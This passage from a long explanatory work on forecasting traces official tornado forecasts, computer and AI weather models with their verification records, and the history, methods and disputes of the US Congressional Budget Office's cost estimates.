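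By 1948 the Weather Bureau no longer had a formal ban on forecasting tornadoes. Corfidi dates the end of the ban to 1938, as does Coleman in *The 1883 Holden Tornado Warning System and Its Applications Today*. Atlas Obscura says the 1938 change only let forecasters mention tornadoes to emergency personnel, and that the ban really ended in 1950. The later date comes from a circular by the Bureau's chief, Francis Reichelderfer, *Statements Concerning Tornado Forecasting* (1950). He complained that his own staff kept telling the press they were not permitted to forecast tornadoes, and stated that "no regulation or order" forbade it. So the rule had probably gone by then, but staff still acted as if it applied. Reichelderfer also asked for a "good probability of verification" before anyone issued a tornado forecast, which gave cautious forecasters a reason to keep issuing none.

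The Air Force then put the Bureau in an awkward position. In 1951 it set up a warning centre under Fawbush and Miller for its bases across the country, and many of the centre's forecasts reached the public. In early March 1952, after tornadoes in Alabama, Arkansas and Georgia, people learned that the Air Force had warned its bases in the region but not the towns. The Air Force responded by forbidding its staff to release forecasts to the public. This increased public and congressional pressure on the Bureau, which had its own forecasting unit ready within days.

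The unit issued its first public bulletin on 17 March 1952. Two tornadoes followed in Texas, both outside the area it had named. Reichelderfer said the next day that he did not expect the public to find such forecasts very acceptable. The second bulletin, on 21 March, was much more successful in Arkansas, Tennessee and Kentucky, although the storms killed more than 200 people.

As late as 1952, the head of the Bureau's forecast division predicted that hysteria would kill more people than tornadoes. As successful forecasts became known, the Bureau began to worry instead that false alarms would make people indifferent. Most public doubt had gone by the late 1950s, which Corfidi credits to the forecasts' success and to campaigns that taught people what to do.

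The new forecasters also found that they could change their results by changing the size of the area they named. Airlines complained that the areas were too large, and the Bureau cut the average from nearly 38,000 square miles in 1952 to under 15,000 in 1954. Accuracy fell, and the average soon rose again to about 27,000.

### What a buyer of forecasts should ask for

An official who pays for forecasts should start by asking for the full table, because Finley's four counts are enough to calculate every score described here but can't be recovered from "96.6%". In 1893 the German meteorologist Wladimir Köppen used Finley's figures to argue that no single number could express what a set of forecasts was worth.

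To judge skill, the official also needs to know how well a simple rule would have done on the same occasions. Random guessing is usually too easy to beat, and in 1889 the American forecaster H. H. Clayton argued for comparing forecasts with well-known facts about the local climate.

Finally, the official has to know how much harm each kind of error does. Percentage correct treats a false alarm and a missed tornado as equally bad, which is why Finley scored lower than someone who always predicted no tornado. A writer named Nichols objected in 1890 that a more destructive event justifies a warning at a lower probability, and that a forecast should be judged by whether people do better with it than without it.

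Suppose that taking precautions costs $1 each time and prevents a loss of $L if a tornado comes. According to Finley's table, someone who followed his forecasts would have spent $100 and prevented 28 losses, which beats doing nothing if L is more than about 3.6. Someone who took precautions on all 2,803 occasions would have spent another $2,703 to prevent the other 23 losses, which is worthwhile only if L is more than about 118. Following Finley was therefore the best of the three policies if L was between those two values. Doing nothing was best if L was lower, and always taking precautions was best if it was higher.

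By the same arithmetic, the Signal Corps was right to withhold the forecasts only if each warning did more than 28% of the harm that a warning could prevent when a tornado came. Its report instead compared the alarm that warnings would cause with all the damage a tornado does, much of which no warning could have prevented.

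## Weather forecasting by computer, from 1950 to the AI models now in use

FitzRoy and the Tinker forecasters relied on what they knew of past storms, whereas numerical weather prediction calculates the coming weather from physical equations.

### How a computer forecast works

The calculation starts with observations of pressure, temperature, wind and humidity from weather stations, ships, buoys, balloons, aircraft and satellites. These cover the world unevenly, but the calculation requires a value at every point of a three-dimensional grid. So the weather service takes its previous forecast for the present hour and adjusts it towards the new readings, giving more weight to whichever is usually more accurate. Suppose the forecast gives 10°C at some point, a balloon measures 13°C, and the forecast's average squared error is twice the balloon's. The balloon's reading then gets twice the weight,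 and the best estimate is 12°C. Doing this for the whole atmosphere produces an estimate of the present weather called an analysis.

The computer then applies the equations for moving air, heat and moisture at each point to find how fast the wind or pressure there is changing. It multiplies that rate by a short interval, often a few minutes, and adds the result to the current value to get the state of the atmosphere slightly later. It repeats these steps until it reaches the day the forecast is for.

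Finally, a human forecaster corrects the result and decides what to tell the public. The forecaster may know that the model predicts overly warm nights in a certain valley, or that it tends to move storms too slowly.

### The first computer forecasts

The British scientist Lewis Fry Richardson had imagined 64,000 people doing this arithmetic by hand, according to *The History of Numerical Weather Prediction* from the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), the parent agency of the US National Weather Service. In 1950 a group led by the meteorologist Jule Charney and the mathematician John von Neumann tried it on ENIAC, an army computer with 18,000 valves. Francis Reichelderfer, the Weather Bureau chief who was so cautious about tornado forecasts, helped them get access to it.

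*The ENIAC Forecasts* (Lynch, 2008) describes how five meteorologists worked at the army's laboratory in Maryland for 33 days and nights and punched about 100,000 cards. They used a simple equation that treats the atmosphere as a single layer and assumes that each parcel of air keeps its total spin as it moves. Their grid had 19 by 16 points, hundreds of kilometres apart. They completed four 24-hour forecasts of the large-scale air flow several kilometres up. Each took about 24 hours to compute, just fast enough to keep pace with the weather.

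The team judged the results by eye and called one of them "uniformly poor". More than half a century later, Lynch scored all four forecasts against persistence, the rule that tomorrow will be the same as today. As with Finley's tornado forecasts, the result depended on the score used. By root-mean-square error (the square root of the average squared error), the computer beat persistence in one case, lost in one and roughly tied in the other two, which Lynch counts as losses in his introduction. By a score based on how steeply pressure changes from place to place, which largely determines the wind, the computer won three and tied one.

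The results impressed meteorologists, and in 1954 the Weather Bureau, the Air Force and the Navy set up a joint forecasting unit, according to the IEEE Computer Society's *Jule G. Charney*. Its early forecasts were bad. *The decade the forecast got good* (2026) quotes Fred Shuman, the unit's first employee, who wrote that the models had "very serious defects" and that the first effective one came in 1958. Models that divided the atmosphere into several layers did so poorly that forecasters went back to a single layer. Forecasters still drew charts by hand in these years, so the computer's failures probably did the public little harm.

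### How the record grew

Weather services that forecast every day can check their accuracy several hundred times a year. They compare each forecast with the analysis for the day it predicted, and they test a new version of a model against the old one before switching. They also exchange observations, as FitzRoy did with France, and compare standard scores through the World Meteorological Organization, the UN's weather agency. The best-known scores come from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), which European governments fund jointly. Meteorologists often say that forecasts have gained about one day of useful range per decade, meaning that a five-day forecast is now about as good as a four-day forecast was ten years ago.

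Every six hours during a storm, the US National Hurricane Center forecasts the storm's position and peak wind up to five days ahead. After the season, its staff reconstruct what each storm did and publish their average errors beside those of the competing models. *Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) gives average position errors for the Atlantic in 2025 of 20 nautical miles at 12 hours and 162 at five days. The centre measures skill by comparing its errors with those of a simple program that uses only the storm's current motion and the behaviour of past storms. The official two-day forecasts had errors 72% smaller than that program's. Over about two decades, the centre's errors at one to three days have fallen by about 75%.

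The centre also reports against yearly targets under a 1993 law on government performance, and in 2025 it missed both of its Atlantic targets. Its two-day position error was 53.4 nautical miles against a goal of 52, and its two-day wind error was 13.7 knots against a goal of 10. Staff blamed the wind miss on an unusually large share of cases in which storms strengthened very fast. The simple program for wind speed had errors up to 90% larger than usual, so the season really was hard to forecast. For the fast-strengthening storms, the centre uses the critical success index, which is Gilbert's 1884 ratio without his subtraction of lucky hits.

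### The storm of October 1987

The Met Office had decades of experience with computer forecasts when a storm from the Bay of Biscay crossed southern England on the night of 15 October 1987. According to the Met Office's *The Great Storm of 1987*, forecasters were already expecting severe weather four or five days beforehand. As the day approached, the models' predictions shifted the worst of it south, so that it would only skim the English coast. The Met Office issued gale warnings for the Channel at 6:30 am on the 15th and severe gale warnings four hours later. But that evening's national broadcasts emphasized rain, and most people went to bed without hearing of exceptional winds. At 1:35 am the Met Office warned the Ministry of Defence that civil authorities might need military help.

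A gust at Shoreham, in Sussex, reached 115 mph at 3:10 am. The storm felled about 15 million trees and killed 18 people, although the Met Office's *30th Anniversary of the 1987 Storm* puts the deaths at 22. The television forecaster Michael Fish became notorious for telling viewers not to worry about a hurricane. He was talking about a different storm, over the western Atlantic, which did not reach Britain.

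The head of the Met Office held an internal inquiry, and two outside academics, Sir Peter Swinnerton-Dyer and Robert Pearce, reviewed its findings. The defence secretary, whose ministry then ran the Met Office, summarised their report in a parliamentary answer (Hansard, 1988). Uncertainty about the starting conditions over Biscay had led the computer forecasts to disagree, and the forecasters correcting them had failed to recognise that the computers would underestimate the wind over Britain. The assessors held no individual seriously to blame. The minister published both reports and accepted every recommendation, including better training, more senior staff on forecasting duty, more observations and a review of how warnings reached the emergency services.

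The Galton inquiry of 1866 had considered whether official forecasts should continue at all, but by 1987 the government took them for granted and wanted to know how to improve them. The Met Office's *Lessons and legacy of the Great Storm of 1987* lists the improvements that followed: deep-ocean buoys around the British Isles that report every hour, far more satellite data, and a national service for severe weather warnings. The grid points of its global model were 150 km apart in 1987 and are now about 10 km apart. Meteorologists also identified the "sting jet", a stream of dry air descending from high up, which had strengthened the storm but was unknown in 1987.

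The Met Office maintains that it did no worse than other European forecasters. That may be right, but it is the Met Office's own assessment, and it is more about the forecast than the warning. The London fire brigade received a warning of severe weather that television viewers did not.

### Ensembles

In 1987 the computer forecasts disagreed, and forecasters had no systematic way to turn the disagreement into a probability. Small errors in the analysis grow as the calculation runs forward, so in an ensemble forecast the weather service runs the model many times from slightly different starting points, each consistent with the observations. If 10 of 50 runs show violent winds in Sussex, the service can put the chance at about 20%. In the terms used for Finley's forecasts, a precaution that costs $1 is then worth taking if it would prevent a loss of more than $5. ECMWF and the American weather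 service began issuing ensemble forecasts in late 1992.

The 20% is reliable only if the runs typically differ from each other by about as much as they differ from the actual weather. Often they differ too little. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, checked ECMWF's physical ensemble on temperatures over land in 2022. The spread among its runs was 65–70% of the right size for the first days and about 88% at five days. An official who saw all the runs agree should therefore have been less certain than the agreement implied. Many services correct for this statistically before they issue a forecast.

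### How AI weather models learn

An AI weather model replaces the equations with patterns that a neural network has learned from past weather. Developers give the network the analysis for, say, noon on a day in 1985, have it predict the analysis for 6 pm, and adjust its internal settings to reduce the error. They repeat this over decades of past weather. To make a forecast, the network starts from today's analysis and uses each prediction as the starting point for the next (Lang and Magnusson, 2025, *AIFS ENS becomes operational*).

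Someone must still collect observations and turn them into an analysis, and most AI models rely on physical models for this. ECMWF reports in its newsletter that the vast majority of AI systems learn from ERA5, its reconstruction of past weather, and start their forecasts from its daily analyses. ECMWF made ERA5 by combining old observations with a physical model. In the CBS News article *NOAA says its new AI-driven weather models improve forecast speed and accuracy*, Daryl Kleist, a deputy director at NOAA's modelling centre, said that much of the AI models' gain in skill came from training on such analyses.

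The early AI models blurred sharp features and weakened storms because developers trained them to minimise squared error. Suppose a storm is equally likely to pass over a town, bringing winds of 60 knots, or to miss it, leaving 20 knots. A network trained this way does best by predicting the average, 40 knots, although neither outcome would bring that wind. Newer models avoid the problem by producing an ensemble, in which some runs have the storm over the town and others do not. Some developers train them with a score that extends Brier's from a yes-or-no event to a range of temperatures or winds.

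ECMWF began running an AI model, AIFS, as part of its regular service on 25 February 2025. ECMWF (2025) reported that AIFS outperformed leading physical models by up to 20% on many measures and used about a thousandth of the energy per forecast. On 1 July, ECMWF added an ensemble of 51 AI forecasts, at a lower resolution than the physical ensemble.

NOAA followed in December 2025 with three models. Its staff built the first, AIGFS, by taking GraphCast, a model from Google's AI company DeepMind, and training it further on NOAA's and ECMWF's analyses. Wang, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *The AIGFS, AIGEFS, and Hybrid GEFS (HGEFS) Applications*, describe all three:

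| Model | Make-up | Computing per forecast | Reported performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIGFS | One AI forecast, up to 16 days ahead | 0.3% of the physical model's | Generally better, especially for Atlantic cyclone tracks at 5–6 days |
| AIGEFS | 31 AI forecasts | 9% of the physical ensemble's | Comparable to the physical ensemble |
| HGEFS | The 31 AI forecasts plus 31 physical ones | Requires both ensembles | Better than either ensemble alone |

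By the December launch, NOAA was more confident about AIGEFS and said it extended useful skill by 18 to 24 hours, according to insideHPC's *NOAA Deploys AI-Driven Global Weather Models* (2025). The 0.3% figure also somewhat overstates how much computing AIGFS saves, because the physical model in that comparison used a grid about twice as fine. Kleist acknowledged that the computing figures leave out training.

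NOAA's developers admit that AIGFS forecasts the strength of tropical cyclones somewhat worse than the physical model, and that HGEFS forecasts it worse than the physical ensemble. The cause is probably the same blurring, made worse by a coarse grid. Some smoothing does little harm to the large-scale winds that mainly determine a cyclone's path, but it weakens the cyclone's strongest winds, which lie in a narrow ring around the centre.

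### Can AI models forecast records?

AI models learn from past weather, so they might do badly on weather more extreme than anything in their training data. Two papers from October 2026 tested this on 2022, a year the models had not trained on. Both compared forecasts with the highest temperatures recorded at each place between 1979 and 2017, and their conclusions at first seem incompatible.

Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, compared single forecasts from three AI models with ECMWF's high-resolution physical run, at lead times of one to ten days. Their results for record heat work out as follows for every 100 records that occurred (the last column is the critical success index, calculated from the others):

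| | Records forecast | Correct | False alarms | Critical success index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECMWF physical run | 152 | 53 | 99 | 0.27 |
| GraphCast | 60 | 30 | 30 | 0.23 |
| Aurora (Microsoft) | 38 | 27 | 11 | 0.24 |

The physical run predicted many more of the records than the AI models did, but it also raised many more false alarms. An earlier study had scored the models only on occasions when a record occurred, and concluded that physical models were better. Biegert and colleagues got the same ranking with that method, but it favours a forecaster who constantly predicts records, because it ignores false alarms. When they used a score that can penalise a false alarm three times as heavily as a miss, the AI models scored better at longer lead times.

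Neither penalty is based on the cost of a heatwave. Someone who followed the physical run instead of Aurora would have taken 114 more precautions and prevented 26 more losses, which would have been worthwhile if a loss cost more than about four times as much as a precaution. A hospital that could save lives by preparing for a heatwave should probably have followed the physical run, while a business facing expensive precautions and small losses might have preferred Aurora.

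A user can also adjust for a cautious model, for example by preparing whenever Aurora's forecast comes within a degree of the record. Biegert and colleagues found that all the models contained roughly the same information about extremes, though Pangu-Weather, the third AI model, contained somewhat less. The models differed mainly in calibration. Some of the same researchers had earlier found, in *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026), that the AI models usually contained more information than the physical one after such an adjustment.

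Wessel and colleagues argue that comparing single forecasts is the wrong test. A single AI forecast is usually an estimate of the average outcome, whereas a single physical run is one possible outcome, so the physical run will naturally reach extremes more often. They compared ensembles instead, and the AI models won clearly. Three days ahead, the Brier score for record heat was 24% better for Google's WeatherNext 2 than for ECMWF's physical ensemble, and 21% better for WeatherGen, another AI ensemble. Statistical correction improved the physical ensemble by only 14%. Between 39% and 45% of the records were hotter than every run in the uncorrected physical ensemble, compared with 9–21% for the AI ensembles. (Even a perfect ensemble would miss some, because choosing only the record days selects cases that turned out hotter than expected.)

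This is the fairer comparison for an official who uses probabilities, and it removes much of the worry that AI models cannot forecast beyond their training data. But it covers only heat in one year. Biegert and colleagues found that Aurora's single forecast caught about 10% of record winds, while the physical run caught 38%. Wessel and colleagues did not test whether AI ensembles close that gap.

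### Two hurricane seasons with AI

The National Hurricane Center first used AI models in its live forecasts in 2025. DeepMind's model slightly beat the official Atlantic track forecasts up to three days ahead, and in the eastern Pacific it beat them from two to five days ahead. On wind speed, the official Atlantic forecasts were about as good as DeepMind's. In the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett*, Hogsett said that the official forecast surpassed any individual model in skill and consistency, but the centre's own verification report does not support that for track accuracy in 2025.

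DeepMind's lead grew in 2026. James Franklin, a former branch chief at the centre, scored the season's forecasts up to 6 September for the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific. His figures, in Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026), show that DeepMind's track errors were up to 30% smaller than the official ones at five days. Its forecasts of storm strength were about as accurate as the official ones. In 2025, ECMWF's AI model had predicted strength less accurately than a simple climatological rule. In August 2026, ECMWF added a correction to its single AI forecast that cut the strength error by two-thirds in tests on 2025 storms, but it had not yet applied the correction to the ensemble.

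Average error also does not measure how much a forecast changes from one run to the next. When Hurricane Lowell approached Hawaii in September, DeepMind's forecasts had the smallest errors overall but swung back and forth. The official forecast moved steadily east, and Franklin thought it had settled on the right track sooner. Emergency managers cannot reverse an evacuation order every six hours, so the centre deliberately gives up a little accuracy for consistency.

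In October 2026, the physical models forecast a track for Hurricane Isaias further west than the AI models did. The National Hurricane Center's *Hurricane Isaias Discussion Number 7* (2026), issued early on 8 October, explained that the official track leaned towards DeepMind's model and a weighted blend of models because these had been the best guides to storm tracks that year. Isaias struck Destin, Florida, the next day. *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal* (Lowry, 2026) reports that the physical ensembles had put the landfall too far west and at least 24 hours too late, while DeepMind's model had predicted the time to within a few hours three days ahead.

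That analysis comes from HurriLab, a company that Hogsett founded after leading the hurricane centre's adoption of AI, so he has some stake in its success. Isaias was also the only Atlantic hurricane of 2026, according to NOAA's *Hurricane season wrap-up* (2026). The two seasons of scores, most of them from the busier Pacific, are stronger evidence for DeepMind's track forecasts.

### Why services run both, and why they moved quickly

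Weather services keep their physical models partly because AI models need the analyses that the physical models help produce. Wessel and colleagues note that researchers have begun building AI models that forecast directly from observations, so this dependence may weaken. For now, a government that shut down its physical model to save money could lose the starting point for its AI forecasts.

Running both kinds of model also gives better forecasts, because they make different mistakes. If they are equally accurate and their errors have a correlation of r, the average of the two forecasts has a squared error (1 + r)/2 times that of either model. With a correlation of 0.6, it is 20% lower, and with identical errors it is no lower. This probably explains much of why NOAA's hybrid ensemble beats both of the ensembles it combines. A forecaster can also allow for the models' different weaknesses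 by taking a storm's track from DeepMind's model and relying more on other guidance for the storm's strength.

The hurricane centre relied on an AI model in an emergency about a year after first using such models in live forecasts, whereas official tornado forecasts took almost 70 years to return after Finley. Much of what the new models needed already existed. Governments had paid for decades of observations and analyses, which developers could use for training. Developers of language models that forecast political events have no comparable archive. The new weather models also produced the same kind of output as the old ones, so weather services could score both the same way from the first day. NOAA's *NCEP AIGEFS/HGEFS Operational Verification* shows such scores for its AI and physical ensembles side by side. The hurricane centre and outsiders like Franklin scored Google's model, so nobody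 had to trust Google to evaluate it.

Forecasters were also long used to working with tools they did not fully trust. Hogsett says the centre tested the AI models before using any of them for a decision, and forecasters then spent a season learning where each one was weak. They still often cannot tell why an AI model has produced a particular track, and he expects a fuller answer to take a few years. For now they rely mainly on the scores, and a person at the centre still signs the forecast.

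## The Congressional Budget Office

The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimates what proposed American laws would cost. Congress has built many of its own rules around those estimates, even though the CBO often never learns whether they were right, unlike weather forecasters, who find out within days.

### Why Congress wanted its own numbers

In the early 1970s President Nixon routinely signed spending bills and then refused to spend the money on programmes he opposed, a practice called impoundment. Congress was poorly placed to fight him over the budget because its committees passed tax and spending laws one at a time and nobody planned the total. The president's budget was the only complete plan. Congress responded with a law that let the president cancel spending only with congressional approval, created a budget committee in each chamber, and set up CBO to supply figures that did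 not come from the White House (Joyce 2024, *The Congressional Budget and Impoundment Control Act at 50*). Nixon signed it on 12 July 1974, when the Watergate scandal had left him weak, and resigned less than a month later.

The two chambers disagreed about what the new office was for. Robert Reischauer, who later ran it, compared the House's idea to a manhole. Someone would lift the cover, drop in a bill, and twenty minutes later a hand would pass up a piece of paper with the cost on it. The Senate wanted an office that also analysed policy, and its candidate for director, Alice Rivlin, won. Rivlin was an economist who had served in Democratic administrations and worked at the Brookings Institution, which many members considered left of centre.

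Rivlin hired people for their technical skill and separated the staff who estimated the cost of bills from those who wrote longer studies. She also decided that CBO would never recommend a policy, since an office that favours a bill gives the bill's opponents a reason to distrust its estimates. Congress wanted the same thing. According to CBO's *A Profile of the Congressional Budget Office* (1990), the lawmakers who approved the office's first budget wrote that "debate over public policy must be conducted by elected officials".

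CBO also published its assumptions and methods, so outsiders could criticise an estimate, though they could not always reproduce it. According to the 1990 profile, CBO and its White House counterpart, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), could not replicate each other's figures.

The second director, Rudolph Penner, was a Republican who kept Rivlin's staff and practices, which helped them outlast her. Unlike Britain's Office for Budget Responsibility, whose forecasts the government uses for its own budget, CBO works for the legislature. It is therefore well protected from the president but less so from Congress, which appoints its director and approves its funding every year.

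### How CBO makes a cost estimate

CBO starts from a baseline, its projection of revenue and spending if current laws stay as they are. The baseline includes changes already written into law. For example, American taxpayers could deduct up to $40,000 of state and local taxes in 2025, but the law cuts the limit to $10,000 after 2029, and CBO (2025) assumes that the cut will happen. One large exception is funding for defence and most government departments, which Congress has to renew every year. CBO generally assumes that Congress will renew it, with an increase for inflation.

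Analysts then estimate how people, firms and agencies would behave differently under the bill, and how that would affect spending and revenue each year. The bill's cost estimate, or score, is the sum of the yearly differences from the baseline over ten years (originally five). The staff of Congress's Joint Committee on Taxation do this work for most tax provisions, and CBO passes on their figures. A standard score generally leaves out the bill's effects on the wider economy and any benefits to the public.

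The hard part of estimating a bill's effects is often deciding what would have happened without it. President Carter's energy plan of 1977 included a tax credit for home insulation. Rivlin (1977), in *Statement of Alice M. Rivlin*, told a House committee that about 24 million households would probably insulate their homes again by 1985, but that some 16 million of them would do so without the credit because fuel had become so expensive. CBO therefore counted only the other 8 million households' savings as an effect of the credit, about 120,000 of the roughly 400,000 barrels of oil a day that all the new insulation would save.

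### Why members obey a score they doubt

Each year's budget resolution is supposed to limit how much each committee's bills can add to spending. The 1974 act requires CBO to estimate the cost of nearly every bill that a committee sends to the full chamber, apart from the annual funding bills. If the estimate exceeds the limit, any member can raise a formal objection, called a point of order. In the Senate, it usually takes 60 of the 100 votes to set the objection aside.

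The score matters even more under a procedure called reconciliation, which limits debate to 20 hours so that the minority cannot filibuster and a simple majority can pass the bill. The bill must meet budget targets, and under the Senate's "Byrd rule" it may not increase deficits after the years it covers. A senator who does not believe CBO's estimate still needs a more favorable one from CBO, much as members who wanted a dam needed the Army Corps's finding in Porter's account.

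Most of this influence is out of public view. Committee staff ask CBO for informal estimates while drafting a bill, and Joyce reports that they often rewrite it when the preliminary figure is too high. During the debate over the Affordable Care Act, President Obama pledged not to sign a bill that added to the deficit. A former Senate aide said the pledge had "handed CBO the keys".

A comparison from the 1980s suggests that much of CBO's influence comes from the rules. From 1983 to 1989, CBO also made between 470 and 675 estimates a year of what bills would cost state and local governments. These covered many of the same bills as its federal estimates, and members presumably trusted the office equally on both. But no limit depended on the state and local estimates, and CBO conceded that they had "little or no impact".

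### Three presidents displeased

CBO questioned President Ford's budget assumptions soon after it opened, which made Republicans in Congress more suspicious of Rivlin. Ford's successor, Jimmy Carter, was a Democrat, like the majority in Congress. His main domestic priority was an energy plan, which his administration said would cut oil imports by 4.5 million barrels a day by 1985. Rivlin estimated that it would cut them by 3.6 million.

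Most of the gap came from coal. The administration expected 44% of new industrial users of fuel to choose coal under the plan, while CBO expected 33%, because coal was hard to transport and raised environmental concerns. The rest came mainly from insulation that people would have installed anyway. CBO examined only part of the plan and accepted another 1.3 million barrels of the claimed savings without analysing them.

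That year CBO estimated that Carter's welfare plan would cost $17 billion, more than three times the White House figure. The Los Angeles Times article *CBO Director Fiercely Adheres to Nonpartisan Course* credits the estimate with killing the plan "single-handedly". That is probably too strong, but Republicans did begin to think better of the office.

Ronald Reagan took office in 1981 promising to cut taxes, spend more on defence and balance the budget. His figures depended on fast economic growth, which CBO did not expect. Muris (2004), a former Reagan official, compares the forecasts made for 1982 in March 1981:

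| Change in 1982 | Administration | CBO | Private consensus | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real output | 4.2% | 2.5% | 3.7% | −1.9% |
| Prices | 8.3% | 9.2% | 8.6% | 6.0% |
| Output in current dollars | 12.8% | 11.9% | 12.6% | 4.0% |

CBO was closest on real output and furthest off on prices. The bottom row matters most for revenue, because people pay tax on their incomes in current dollars. CBO missed that figure by 7.9 percentage points and the administration missed it by 8.8, so both would have expected far too much revenue. Joyce says the dispute cemented CBO's reputation for calling things as it saw them. CBO deserved that reputation because it was willing to disagree, but its forecast was only a little better than the one it criticised.

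In eight of the nine budgets for fiscal years 1982 to 1990, CBO expected the president's proposals to produce larger deficits than the administration did, by an average of $22 billion. Different economic assumptions explained almost half of the difference.

### The 1994 health plan

President Clinton's health plan would have guaranteed everyone health insurance. Employers and households would have paid premiums to new purchasing bodies called health alliances, which would have passed the money to insurers. The administration expected the plan to reduce deficits by about $60 billion from 1995 to 2000. CBO's *An Analysis of the Administration's Health Proposal*, published in February 1994, estimated that the plan would instead increase them by more than $70 billion.

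CBO called this gap small compared with the uncertainty. It expected almost no effect on the deficit by 2004 and thought savings were possible after that. It also considered its figures for 2004 the most important in the study and the least certain.

CBO and the administration differed mainly on subsidies to employers. CBO expected higher premiums than the administration did, and it expected low-wage workers to become concentrated in the firms that qualified for subsidies. The estimated effect on the deficit depended heavily on premiums. The plan would have reduced the 2004 deficit by $40 billion with the administration's premiums, but increased it by $38 billion with premiums 10% above CBO's own estimate.

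CBO also had to decide whether the premiums were private payments or federal revenue. Precedents were mixed. The budget included a privately managed health fund for retired coal miners, for example, but left out boards that collected compulsory fees from farmers to promote products such as milk. CBO concluded that the programme was federal because federal law would create the right to insurance, set the benefits and force people to pay. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, also cited the miners' fund in *The Economic and Budget Impact of the Clinton Health Plan*.

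CBO also had a practical reason to include the alliances in the budget. If they were left out, Congress could cut its payments to them, let premiums rise to fill the gap, and report a saving.

The decision hardly affected the deficit, since the alliances would pay out what they took in. But it added $513 billion to both projected revenue and projected spending for 2004. With the plan's other costs, recorded federal spending that year would have been $2.99 trillion instead of $2.42 trillion, or 23% more. Clinton had presented the plan as a change to private insurance, and his opponents could now cite CBO when they called it a huge expansion of government. CBO described its view as "strictly advisory" and asked Congress to settle the question by law.

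A White House aide complained to the Los Angeles Times about "a bunch of budget wonks", while the senior Republican on the Senate Budget Committee praised Reischauer for giving his honest view. Reischauer was a Democrat appointed by a Democratic Congress, and he wanted health reform. He told a House committee that he felt "a great sense of foreboding" about how people would use the report.

The plan failed later that year. Joyce thinks the estimate contributed, though insurers and many businesses had also campaigned against the plan. A partisan office would be unlikely to contradict its own party's president at such a moment, so the episode is good evidence of CBO's independence. It doesn't show whether the estimate was accurate, because the plan never took effect and its actual cost can't be known.

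### The record

CBO can at least check its baseline projections against actual results. CBO (2026) reported in January that its revenue projections for 1983 to 2024 had missed by an average of about 6%, and its spending projections by about 3%. These averages ignore whether each projection was too high or too low. CBO usually made the projections several months before the fiscal year began.

CBO's June 2024 projection of 2025 revenue was $334 billion too low, again about 6%. Its January 2025 projection was $203 billion too low, and tariffs accounted for about half of that miss. CBO had projected $76 billion in customs duties, and the government collected $195 billion. The office is not supposed to guess what a president will do, so it had assumed that the tariffs in force on 17 January would continue. Donald Trump took office three days later and raised them. CBO still counted the whole miss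 as an error, although it also published figures without customs duties.

A 6% error is hard to judge on its own. The January report compares it with CBO's past errors but not with a simple rule, such as last year's revenue plus average growth, so it does not measure skill. CBO (2025), a broader review of economic forecasts going back as far as 1976, compares the office's forecasts with those of the administration and two surveys of private forecasters. CBO's accuracy was broadly similar to theirs. That is reassuring but unsurprising, since CBO's forecasts usually stay fairly close to the private consensus and most forecasters miss the same recessions.

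CBO has a clearer advantage when a White House is promoting its own policies. The Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget, which campaigns for smaller deficits, has followed the Trump administration's projections for the 2025 tax law in its *Trump CEA Projections Tracker*. Those projections were far more optimistic than CBO's, and growth and revenue have so far fallen well short of them.

### Why nobody can check most scores

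Congress's rules depend mostly on the scores of individual bills, and baseline errors are weak evidence of how accurate those scores are. The scores themselves can be hard to check. A committee may change a bill after seeing its score, so that the estimate no longer matches the bill, and if Congress rejects the bill, there is no outcome to compare with the estimate.

Even when a bill passes unchanged, its cost is the difference between what the government spends and what it would have spent without the law, and nobody can observe the second amount. Analysts also can't easily find the law's effect in the totals. An average error in forecasting 2025 revenue would have been about $310 billion, so a tax cut worth $5 billion a year would have been too small to detect. CBO updates its old baselines for new laws by adding its own cost estimates, which mixes any error in those estimates with errors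 about the economy.

A recorded figure that seems to check part of a CBO cost estimate may itself be a forecast. CBO estimated how much the 2025 tax and spending law would save through changes to student loans, and the administration then recorded a saving $23 billion smaller. Both figures were forecasts, because the budget records such changes as estimates of future repayments.

The scores that people do check are also a biased sample. Suppose two bills would each cost $100 billion, and Congress will not pass anything scored above that amount. CBO scores one at $80 billion and the other at $120 billion. Its errors average to zero, but only the first bill becomes law, and ten years later it looks as though CBO underestimates costs. Its overestimates are harder to find because they helped to defeat the bills.

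### The critics' case

*Scoring the Score Keepers*, by the spending watchdog OpenTheBooks, accepts that CBO's routine forecasts are generally reliable but argues that the office was far off on the most important laws, such as the 2009 stimulus, the Affordable Care Act and the Inflation Reduction Act of 2022. The selection just described may explain some of this. A more worrying explanation is that CBO can base its estimate for a routine bill on many similar programmes but has few precedents for a law that reorganises a whole market, as it said of Clinton's plan. If so, Congress relies most on CBO's estimates for the laws on which they are least reliable.

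Other critics allege bias. An opinion article on RealClearMarkets (2026) argues that CBO repeatedly underestimates revenue, which makes tax cuts look too expensive, and cites its 25% underestimate of corporate tax receipts in 2022. That error was large, but CBO's average error for corporate tax is 18%, because profits are hard to predict. Its forecasts of total revenue have been too high about as often as too low. CBO has overestimated the deficit about two-thirds of the time, which gives more support to the charge that it is too pessimistic. Even so, its average deficit error is only 0.2% of national output.

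*Hubris in Scorekeeping*, from the newsletter libertylensecon, objects to the confidence that official scores convey. It calculates that taxpayers' responses to the 2025 law could plausibly bring in another $438 billion by 2030. This figure is also a forecast, but it shows how much a reasonable change in assumptions can change the estimate.

CBO often replies to critics that its figure is the middle of a range. This defence would be stronger if the office gave the range more often, because without one nobody can test its calibration. Joyce has urged CBO to say more about uncertainty, but the budget rules require a single number to determine whether a bill exceeds the limit.

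Some critics find it suspicious when a CBO score exactly matches what a bill's sponsors promised. Joyce answers that the sponsors have usually adjusted the bill until the score matched. He also accepts that scores encourage members to think about costs and neglect benefits, but Congress asked CBO to estimate costs.

### The 2025 dispute over the baseline

Many of the tax cuts that Republicans passed in 2017 were set to expire after 2025, partly to comply with the Byrd rule. Most observers expected Congress to extend most of them. But CBO's baseline assumed that taxes would rise on schedule, so CBO would score an extension as very expensive.

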